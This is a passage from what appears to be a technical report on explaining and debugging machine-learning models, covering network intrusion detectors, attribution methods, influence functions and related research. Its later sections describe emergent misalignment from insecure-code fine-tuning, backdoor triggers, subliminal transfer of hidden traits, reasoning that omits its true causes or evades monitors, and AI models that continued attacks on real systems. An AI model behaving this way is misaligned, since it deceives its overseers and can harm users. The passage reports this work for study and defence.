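The last step guards against an atypical result. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran Trustee 50 times on one model, most of the resulting trees largely agreed, but a few matched the others only about 80% of the time.

*Fidelity* measures how well the tree imitates the model. For a classifier, Trustee calculates the F1 score with the model's outputs in place of the correct labels, so a tree that copies all the model's mistakes gets a perfect 1. For a model that outputs a number, it uses

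*R*² = 1 − Σ(*mᵢ* − *tᵢ*)² / Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)²,

where *mᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the outputs of the model and the tree for item *i*, and *m̄* is the model's average output.

Pruning makes the tree readable but removes the rules for rare cases. Jacobs and colleagues argue that small branches often reflect accidents of the training data and that people can ignore them when studying how a model usually decides. That is reasonable for judging a detector before buying it, but poorly suited to tracing a rare fault. If blocked invoices make up 0.5% of a filter's decisions, a tree could match the filter's decisions 99% of the time and still be wrong about every blocked invoice.

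#### What the trees found

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models whose data and code were public, and they describe four of the cases in detail. Every decision tree Trustee produced had a fidelity of at least 0.99 before any pruning for readability.

| Model | What the tree relied on most | How they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that detects VPN traffic | Three bytes near the start of each sample | Altered the three bytes, then the first 128 | F1 stayed at 0.955, then fell to 0.398 |
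| Random forest that detects Heartbleed attacks | The largest packet the server sent | Made 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection sooner | The model detected none |
| nPrintML, an intrusion detector | Bits of the time-to-live | Tried it on a university's traffic | It detected no denial-of-service attacks and few port scans |
| Kitsune, an anomaly detector | The number of packets in a time window | Slowed the attack down | Anomaly scores fell into the normal range |

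The VPN case is the clearest example of a shortcut. A VPN sends traffic through an encrypted connection, and the neural network was supposed to recognise VPN traffic from the raw bytes. But about 90% of the VPN samples lacked the Ethernet header, a block of local addresses that all the other samples had, so from byte 40 onwards the two kinds of sample had different fields in the same positions. Byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a computer's hardware address in the others. A tree with three decision points reproduced all of the network's classifications.

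That perfect score did not mean the tree worked the same way as the network. According to the tree, changing the three bytes should have made the network misclassify all the VPN traffic, but the network's F1 did not change. The missing header had shifted many other bytes, and the network could use those instead. Fidelity measures agreement on existing data, in which all these clues occur together, so it can't show which of them the network uses.

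When Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes, the network did little better than chance. They attribute this to the loss of its shortcuts, which is probably right, but the test also damaged some of the payload. In a VPN sample that uses the common UDP protocol, the headers end at byte 67, so 60 of the altered bytes are payload.

The Heartbleed tree also misrepresented its model, a random forest. Heartbleed was a flaw in encryption software. An attacker sent a short message with a false length, and the server replied with that much data from its memory. A very large reply is a sensible sign of the attack, so the tree used it as its first test. The 1,000 new attacks had equally large replies and would have been caught by this test, but the forest missed them all. It must therefore have relied on more than reply size. The new attacks differed from the original ones mainly in timing,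 because the original attacker had left connections open between messages.

The nPrintML detector turned each connection into 4,480 features, nearly all of them single bits. In its training data, the CIC-IDS2017 collection described in the section on audits, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so the time-to-live separated them well. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live and other prominent features one after another, retraining the model each time. F1 was still 0.990 with only the bits for TCP options left, because each retrained model relied on another shortcut.

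On the university's network, the detector's average F1 was 0.28, so it did not generalize to a new setting. This result does not establish that the time-to-live was the reason, because the two networks differed in many ways. The labels were also uncertain because they came from another detector's alerts (Suricata).

The tree for Kitsune used packet counts, which Arp and colleagues had already shown were enough to detect the recorded attack. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's scores fell, as the tree predicted. They also report likely or potential faults in three other models, which identify operating systems, recognise household devices and choose video quality.

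Three surrogate trees had their main rule tested by changing the traffic, and only Kitsune's predicted the result. All three still led experts to a real weakness, so a surrogate is more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for describing how the model works.

#### Nine models, none of them credible

Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extended their earlier work in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial note that was not peer reviewed. It covers nine models from eight papers, including two newer systems for classifying encrypted traffic. All had reported F1 scores close to 1. The group judged none of them credible, and in every case traced the problem to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used.

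They call their search for papers informal. Even if the nine had been a random sample, finding no credible model among them would be compatible with up to 28% of all such models being sound (0.72⁹ is about 0.05). The more serious gap is that nobody has reported using Trustee on a network model known to be sound. It has found a fault in every model so far, and it might also find one in a good model. The extra tests in the four detailed cases partly address this, because they showed failures directly, without relying on the tree.

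Willinger and colleagues have since built Trustee into a cycle in which engineers find a fault, collect data in which the misleading pattern does not hold, and retrain the model. They also say it has exposed similar weaknesses in *network foundation models*, large models trained on general traffic and then adapted to particular tasks.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

In a controlled test, researchers build a fault into the model and then check whether an explanation reveals it. Unlike the investigators in the cases above, they know in advance what is wrong.

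In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on models with deliberately introduced faults. They trained a model to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Most attribution methods correctly highlighted the background. But when the researchers mislabelled some training examples, the attributions did not reliably reveal which ones. Some methods also gave nearly the same picture after the researchers replaced part of the trained network with random numbers, so their output could not have depended much on what that part had learned.

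If a clerk has mislabelled invoices as malicious in the email filter's training data, an attribution might highlight the words "payment due" in a blocked invoice. That accurately explains the filter's decision, but the same words would be highlighted if the filter had learned them from real fraud, so the attribution alone doesn't reveal that the training labels are wrong.

#### Suspected and unsuspected faults

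The researchers in the bird-and-dog test knew to look at the background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the explanation doesn't know what to look for. They added marks, including a small text tag, a stripe and a blur, to medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and confirmed that the models relied on these marks.

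The explanations worked poorly when the reader did not already suspect the mark. The blur was especially hard to find because, unlike a tag in the corner of an image, it has no particular place for an attribution to highlight. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a mark that the model did not rely on.

Models can also learn from artifacts in network traffic data. In the nPrintML decision tree, one branch classified connections as port scans using a TCP option in the second packet. Most scans in the training data had only one packet, and the software filled in −1 for every value in a missing packet, so the model was detecting the missing packet, not the option itself. Jacobs and colleagues discovered this only when they wondered why the detector had caught any of the university's scans and went back to the original data.

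False alarms make an unguided search harder still. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 detectors rely on a shortcut, and an explanation method points to a shortcut in 80% of those and in 30% of the 90 sound ones. The method would flag 8 faulty detectors and 27 sound ones, so only about 23% of its warnings would be right. This is the base-rate problem again, with faulty models in place of attacks.

An engineer who already suspects that a detector relies on a particular feature often doesn't need an explanation. If the feature is the time-to-live, for example, the engineer can change its value in some recorded attacks and see whether the scores change. This is quick, and it tests the model itself instead of an approximation to it. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a particular feature, but they performed worst in that situation in the 2022 tests.

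### Tests on security models

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2020) compared six attribution methods on four neural networks that detect malware or vulnerable code. They removed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its decision fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the method has found the features the model relied on. Methods that use the network's internal calculations generally did better than those that only query it from outside, such as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. Methods based on random sampling could also rank different features highest when rerun on the same decision.

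This test needs no planted fault, so researchers can use it on any model. However, removing a file's most important features may make it unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may change for that reason alone.

#### Different settings, different explanations

Subasi and colleagues tested whether explanations stay the same when details of the training change, using two collections of network attacks and a decision tree, a linear model and a small neural network. They ranked features with SHAP, with the models' own weights and with *permutation importance*, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model does.

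The feature rankings were fairly stable on the larger dataset, which came from a 5G network. On the other dataset, UDPLag, the top features changed with the method, the model and even the random numbers used to start training. Replacing the routine that updates the neural network's weights also changed them, although such adjustments moved standard performance scores by no more than 0.1%.

They then trained new decision trees on only the three features that a ranking had put at the top. To score them, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

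MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of attacks and harmless items classified correctly, *FP* is the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed attacks. It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Subasi and colleagues called a set of features transferable if the new tree scored at least 0.95. Only one of five sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven on UDPLag.

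The tests use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. A neural network trained on three of SHAP's top features had an accuracy of 99.8% on UDPLag, where over 99% of the traffic is attacks. But it wrongly flagged 131 of 635 harmless connections, and its MCC was only 0.87.

The results of Subasi and colleagues don't support their broad conclusion that explanations based on feature importance have "no tangible practical value" for security experts. Two neural networks that start from different random numbers are different models, and because of underspecification, they may rely on different features. Accurate explanations of the two would then differ. To show that the explanations are at fault, researchers have to explain the same stored model several times, as Warnecke and colleagues did.

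The transfer test has a similar problem. If a detector combines 20 features, an explanation may correctly identify the top three, but those three may not be enough to train another detector.

The stable results on the 5G data may be the most useful part of the study. The decision tree and the linear model relied most on the features Seq and sTtl, and the neural network relied on Seq, dTtl and dHops. Judging by their names, Seq is a sequence number, sTtl and dTtl are the time-to-live at either end of the connection, and dHops is a count of the routers in between. Subasi and colleagues count the differences between such lists as inconsistency, but several of these features could reflect the same thing, the location of the attacking machines in the test network. They also ask how a list of top features could help anyone, but here it could have prompted a check for the same shortcut that Jacobs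 and colleagues found in nPrintML.

#### Comparing explanations with analysts' choices

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used alerts from a working security team at Tallinn University of Technology to train a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones. The network did this almost perfectly on 4,000 test alerts. The researchers explained 2,000 of its decisions with LIME, SHAP and two methods that use the network's internals. *Integrated gradients* adds up the slopes of the output between a neutral input and the real one. *DeepLIFT* compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input.

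| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Match with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 34% |

The faithfulness test replaced random groups of features with neutral values and calculated the correlation between the credit each explanation had given those features and the change in the network's output. DeepLIFT did best by a wide margin, and its explanations hardly changed when the input changed slightly. Integrated gradients did worst on faithfulness. Both methods use the network's internals, so access to them does not guarantee a good explanation.

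The last column compares each method's top five features with five that the university's analysts had named as important. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included between three and four of them. Kalakoti and colleagues treat the analysts' features as the ground truth and call a close match reliable. This is a mistake if the purpose is to find faults, because the network may not rely on the features that analysts would use to judge an alert. If it relied on a shortcut, an accurate explanation that named the shortcut would score lower than an inaccurate one that named the analysts' features.

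A second measure of the match, the share of total credit that went to the analysts' features, is close to useless here. For DeepLIFT it averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, although a share should lie between 0 and 1. These methods also assign negative credit, so the total can be close to zero, which makes the ratio enormous.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using only models that people can understand without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong some of the time, and the user can't tell when. A company that explains a complex model also has to check both the model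 and the explanation.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She says that when data consists of meaningful measurements and the features have been carefully worked on, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Part of her reasoning resembles the argument about underspecification. If many different models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read.

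Subasi and colleagues' results support her view on accuracy. On the 5G data, their decision tree and neural network had almost the same MCC, 0.9991 and 0.9992. On UDPLag, the tree did better, with 0.997 against 0.985. They cite similar results for trees on many other intrusion data sets and recommend starting with trees.

But these data sets may be too easy to show whether complex models outperform simple ones. Earlier audits found that models could exploit faults in one of them, CIC-IDS2017. If a single header field almost completely separates attacks from harmless traffic, a decision tree will do as well as a neural network because both can rely on that field. A complex model might do better than a simple one on data without such shortcuts.

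Jacobs and colleagues reply to Rudin that network data is too rich for experts to design all the useful features by hand. Willinger and colleagues add that experts often can't agree on which features to use. They would let a complex model find the patterns, then extract a decision tree from it for experts to study. The experts might find that some of the tree's rules are shortcuts and learn something new from others.

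Their own results weaken this reply. A tree with three decision points matched the VPN network exactly on the test data, so the network's complexity brought no benefit there. When a small tree imitates a detector that well, a company could deploy the tree instead and know exactly which rules it was running. The Heartbleed results, however, support the reply, because the full tree had 899 nodes, too many to take in at a glance, and the three-branch version left out something important.

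A readable model can learn a shortcut as easily as a complex one, but an engineer can find the rule and delete it if the features mean something to a person. For example, "time-to-live above 64" is meaningful, but most readers would not understand an equally simple rule about one bit of a TCP option.

For tables of connection records, the sensible default is to start with a readable model and ask for evidence before replacing it. No readable model performs comparably for face matching, raw text or agents that write and run code, so Rudin's advice doesn't yet give security teams an alternative there. They have to test the complex model's behaviour, using explanations for ideas about what to test.

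### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Investigators rely on this text when they review an agent's transcripts, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems. The text may not show how the model reached its answer, because developers train models mainly to produce good answers, and a model can write a convincing argument for an answer it reached another way.

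To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that appears to come from the answer key. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

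*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often models mention a hint that changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can still be good evidence when a task is hard enough that the model needs it. A model can copy a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but if using the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model has to do some of them in the text, where a reader can see them. In the paper's experiments, requiring these extra steps made the reasoning much more revealing.

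An investigator should give more weight to a cause's appearance in a model's reasoning than to its absence. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and in no others. A mention then shows that the hint influenced the answer, but the lack of one lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 43% (0.375 / 0.875).

The same applies to Anthropic's transcripts. Opus 4.7's statement that a system was real is strong evidence that the model had detected the signs. Its stated reasons for continuing the attack are weaker evidence of why it did. Researchers could test those reasons as they test hints, by rerunning the scenario with the supposed reason removed.

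### What ETSI asks designers to document

The European standards body uses "explicability" for the ability to show how a system reached a result. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), also called TS 104 224, mostly covers documents and logs rather than methods such as SHAP. It requires designers to describe:

- the purpose of the system and the role of AI in it, in language that a layperson can follow
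- where each data source comes from and how they verified that it is authentic
- what each data source is for
- who is liable for correcting errors in each part of the system.

ETSI strongly recommends, but does not require, that designers describe how they checked the quality of the data and corrected bias. It also suggests that they explain why they chose one source over another.

The documentation for a running system must state which events it logs. Each log entry must contain enough to identify what triggered the event, and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. ETSI doesn't ask for a detailed record of every decision, because that could overload a fast system. A company that logs only the messages its filter blocks would comply, but an investigator would then have no record of the malicious messages the filter let through.

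Designers must also publish the accuracy they expect, and ETSI recommends giving both precision and recall.

These documents could help an investigator find a shortcut that the designers missed. A good description of nPrintML's training data would show that the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, which is enough to make an expert suspicious of the time-to-live. But the designers could meet every requirement without testing what the model relied on. ETSI mentions that explanation methods have exposed misleading patterns in data, but does not require designers to use them.

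Its most useful recommendation for this purpose may be to measure precision and recall on live data as well as stored data. The nPrintML detector had an F1 of 0.999 on its stored test data and 0.28 on the university's traffic. From that comparison, the designers would have known that something was wrong before they could explain it.

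## Tracing a failure back to training data

A feature attribution may show that an email filter blocked an invoice because of the words "payment due", but not which training messages led the filter to treat those words as a warning. *Training-data attribution* estimates which training examples made a model behave as it did. It does this by estimating what the model would have done without a given example in its training data.

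The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a failure is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. The company's filter has 60,000 training messages, so testing each one would take 60,000 rounds of retraining, or almost seven years at an hour each. The random numbers that start each run can also affect a decision more than removing a single message does, so each test would need several runs. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

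### A shortcut that avoids retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to machine learning. They calculate how the model would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing it.

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example *z*. Training on *n* examples finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss *R*(θ). At that minimum, the *gradient* of the average loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero, so ∇*R*(θ₀) = 0. If *z* gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. The new minimum, θ₀ + Δ, satisfies

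∇*R*(θ₀ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ₀ + Δ) = 0.

When Δ is small, each gradient is close to its value at θ₀ plus its rate of change times Δ. Let *H* be the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves, and let *h* be the same table for *z* alone. Because ∇*R*(θ₀) is zero, the equation becomes

ε∇*L*(*z*, θ₀) + (*H* + ε*h*)Δ ≈ 0.

For a very small ε, the term ε*h* hardly matters next to *H*. Dropping it gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ₀). Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*:

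Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ₀).

The gradient measures how strongly the example would shift the parameters on its own, and *H*⁻¹ accounts for how much the rest of the data limits that shift.

A model that predicts the same number, θ, for every input illustrates how accurate the shortcut is. With training data 1, 1, 1 and 9 and loss ½(*z* − θ)², training gives the mean, 3. The gradient for the 9 is 3 − 9 = −6 and *H* is 1, so the estimated effect of removing the 9 is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which would lower the prediction from 3 to 1.5. Retraining without the 9 lowers it to 1, a change of −2.

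The estimate differs from the true change only because it drops ε*h*. Here *h* is 1 and ε is −¼, so *H* + ε*h* is ¾, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true change of exactly −2. The estimate removes the contribution of the 9 but still divides by four examples when only three are left. For this model, the true change is always *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate. With 60,000 examples, the error is less than 0.002%.

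To trace a decision, the software combines Δ with the gradient for that decision, which gives each training example a score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score so that a positive value means the model would be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without that example. If an invoice was wrongly blocked, the training messages with the highest positive scores for the prediction "malicious" are the suspected causes.

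### Tests on small models

Neural networks break some of the assumptions behind the shortcut for estimating how removing a training example changes the loss, because their loss has a complicated shape and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang tested the shortcut on a network that recognises handwritten digits and had not finished training. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, continued training and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. The correlation was 0.86, which is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

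Their spam test is closer to the email filter. They reversed the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then ranked all the emails by how much worse the model would do on each one without training on it. Checking emails from the top of this list uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

Random errors are probably the easiest kind to find this way. This method can miss systematic errors, such as when a clerk marks every invoice from one supplier as malicious. A model trained without one of those invoices would still classify it as malicious because of the others, so each would get a low score.

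In another test, Koh and Liang deliberately created a fault that came from only four training examples. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving 4, of whom 3 had returned. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. Its weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers calculated influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients.

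### Methods for large models

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the full matrix by calculating only its effect on the gradients they needed. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to large language models using EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian one layer at a time.

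Storing the gradients is also difficult. For 60,000 messages and 7 billion parameters, they would take about 1,700 terabytes. *TRAK* (2023) compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the size used in some of the paper's image experiments, the same 60,000 messages need about one gigabyte. TRAK also averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance. To save time, it can use models that have not finished training, or several saved states from one training run.

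*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. TRAK approximates the model's output as a linear function of its parameters. This approximation introduces substantial error, but TRAK still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can hide the influential examples. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to most large neural networks.

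Another weakness of ordinary influence functions is that they often favour training examples that share words with the output under investigation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended buying a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The influence function pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The paper's method, also called Concept Influence, measures a training example's effect on a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil". For the same answer, it pointed to examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

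They also timed both methods and two faster approximations on 1,000 training examples. The last column shows how long each would take on a million examples at the same speed.

| Method | What it calculates | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of an example on an output | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Concept Influence | Effect of an example on an internal direction | 1,170 seconds | 14 days |
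| Projection difference | How much more the example's answer matches the direction than the model's own answer does | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Vector filter | How closely the example matches the direction | 57 seconds | 16 hours |

The times for the first two methods exclude the cost of inverting the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model, which reduced the unwanted trait in most cases. The fast methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the faulty data consisted of wrong answers to school maths problems. The direction-based methods also require the investigator to know which trait to look for.

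#### Matching text

Another approach is to search the training data for passages that also appear in the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. Because the list is sorted, a program can search it by repeated halving, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

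*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace matches a model's output to its training data. The tool splits the output into tokens, finds the longest exact match starting at each word, and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found several phrases that appear word for word in the training data, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

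OLMoTrace is fast and its matches are exact, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output. The model might have learned the same words from other pages. Small changes to the text also make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another search method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

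OLMoTrace is useful for finding copied text, such as a vulnerable function that a coding assistant has reproduced. It can't explain a filter that outputs only "malicious" or "harmless", because there is no text to match.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers can establish that data caused a fault by training several copies of a model on data sets that differ in only one respect. Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller data set, with 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

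The fine-tuned model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, named Hitler as an inspiring historical figure and suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports how often this happened and what the researchers compared it with.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to neutral questions |
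|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | None |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | About 20% |
| The same requests with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that users requested for education | None |
| 500 different examples of insecure code | Few |

The secure-code comparison rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. In the educational comparison, the answers were identical to those in the main data set and only the users' requests differed, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the failure. The model's behaviour also depended on the code going to someone who had not asked for flaws. A person who checked only the answers could not tell the harmful data set from the harmless one.

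The team also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. These models misbehaved broadly with the trigger and behaved normally without it, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

#### Looking for the cause inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also caused it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law and car repair. To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective, which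 they called the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

This is stronger evidence than an attribution alone, because the team changed the feature and observed the result. The team suggests that the model learned such characters in its original training, and that fine-tuning brought them out because they made the bad answers more likely.

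Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier training in good behaviour. In his tests, the fine-tuned model assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the base model, which had not had that training. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against part of this explanation, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. However, that version had learned to act as a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning might have eroded that. Under either explanation, the insecure code triggered behaviour that the model had largely learned elsewhere, so attribution limited to the fine-tuning data finds only part of the cause.

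In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice. These models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models fine-tuned on good advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible for the misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination.

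Fine-tuning reliably caused the fault when it used question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from these documents, but not when it used the documents themselves, although they looked like a convincing source. The documents may still have contributed during the original training, which used far more text in a different format. The team also had to search a substitute collection because the models' developers have not disclosed the real training data. Still, without the fine-tuning test, an investigator could easily have blamed the wrong documents.

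#### Repairs that don't identify the cause

Wang and colleagues found that training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the fault had come from code. An engineer who fixes the problem by adding good health data might therefore wrongly blame the old health data. Such a repair can also be incomplete. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

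It is unclear how often ordinary mistakes cause failures like these. Wang and colleagues tested two shares of insecure code examples and saw mild misalignment at 75% but not at 25%. If a company trains on its own programs, the share with flaws would normally be far below 25%. For health advice, however, 25% was enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues note that language models wrote all the data sets known to cause the effect, so human errors may be less likely to produce it.

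### Traits hidden in numbers

Someone who read the insecure code carefully could find the flaws. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves nothing for a reader to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
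2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model, which has not seen the instruction about the animal, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher model's animal. In one set of tests with the open model Qwen, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50%. The lists had passed a strict filter, and no human reader could have found any reference to wolves in them.

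The numbers contain a signal only in relation to the models. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found it in the places where the teacher and student models would have predicted different digits. When they excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared. Software can therefore find traces that a person can't, as long as the investigator still has both models.

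The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Wolves appeared in up to 98% of one student model's answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in about 1% with a different one. The open model Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

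Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That fits their results on open models, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. Many companies use LoRA, so calling the effect an artifact shouldn't reassure them much.

If another model generated the training data, an investigator cannot rule out the data as the cause of a failure just because it looks clean. The most useful evidence would be a lineage record that names the model and its instructions. Testers should also use the same system prompt as in training, or they may fail to reproduce the fault.

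### Access, stored versions and the number of examples

Tracing a failure back to training data requires access to that data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has only the fine-tuning data. Vetter and colleagues' search shows how uncertain the result becomes when investigators have to substitute other data for the rest. OLMoTrace works because its developers have the full training text of the models it covers.

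The investigator also needs the model that failed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) calculated influence scores for the same training examples in several models. Two training runs of one model gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for bad advice about careers and education. When they removed examples and retrained a model, scores from that same model worked best. A company that has deleted the faulty version and uses its successor to trace the failure may therefore identify the wrong examples.

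#### Faults that come from many examples

In the hospital test, four patients stood out clearly. Paulo and colleagues studied a much harder case. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then tried three ways of removing a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each.

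| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly measured something real, since removing a random fifth made almost no difference. But even the best choice of 1,180 examples left most of the fault in place. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Deleting 95% of the bad advice at random would therefore not have removed the fault. (The 500 examples of insecure code that did little to GPT-4o came from a different kind of data and a different model.)

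Paulo and colleagues also found no convincing explanation for why some examples mattered more. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

Influence functions are also less accurate for large groups of training examples. Suppose the simple model from earlier is trained on fifty 1s and fifty 9s, so it predicts 5. Adding up the estimated effects of removing each 9 gives 50 × (5 − 9)/100 = −2, which would move the prediction to 3. The correct prediction without the 9s is 1. In this model, if a share *s* of the data is bad, the estimated effect of removing it is only 1 − *s* times the true change. Koh and Liang left the effect of large groups as an open question.

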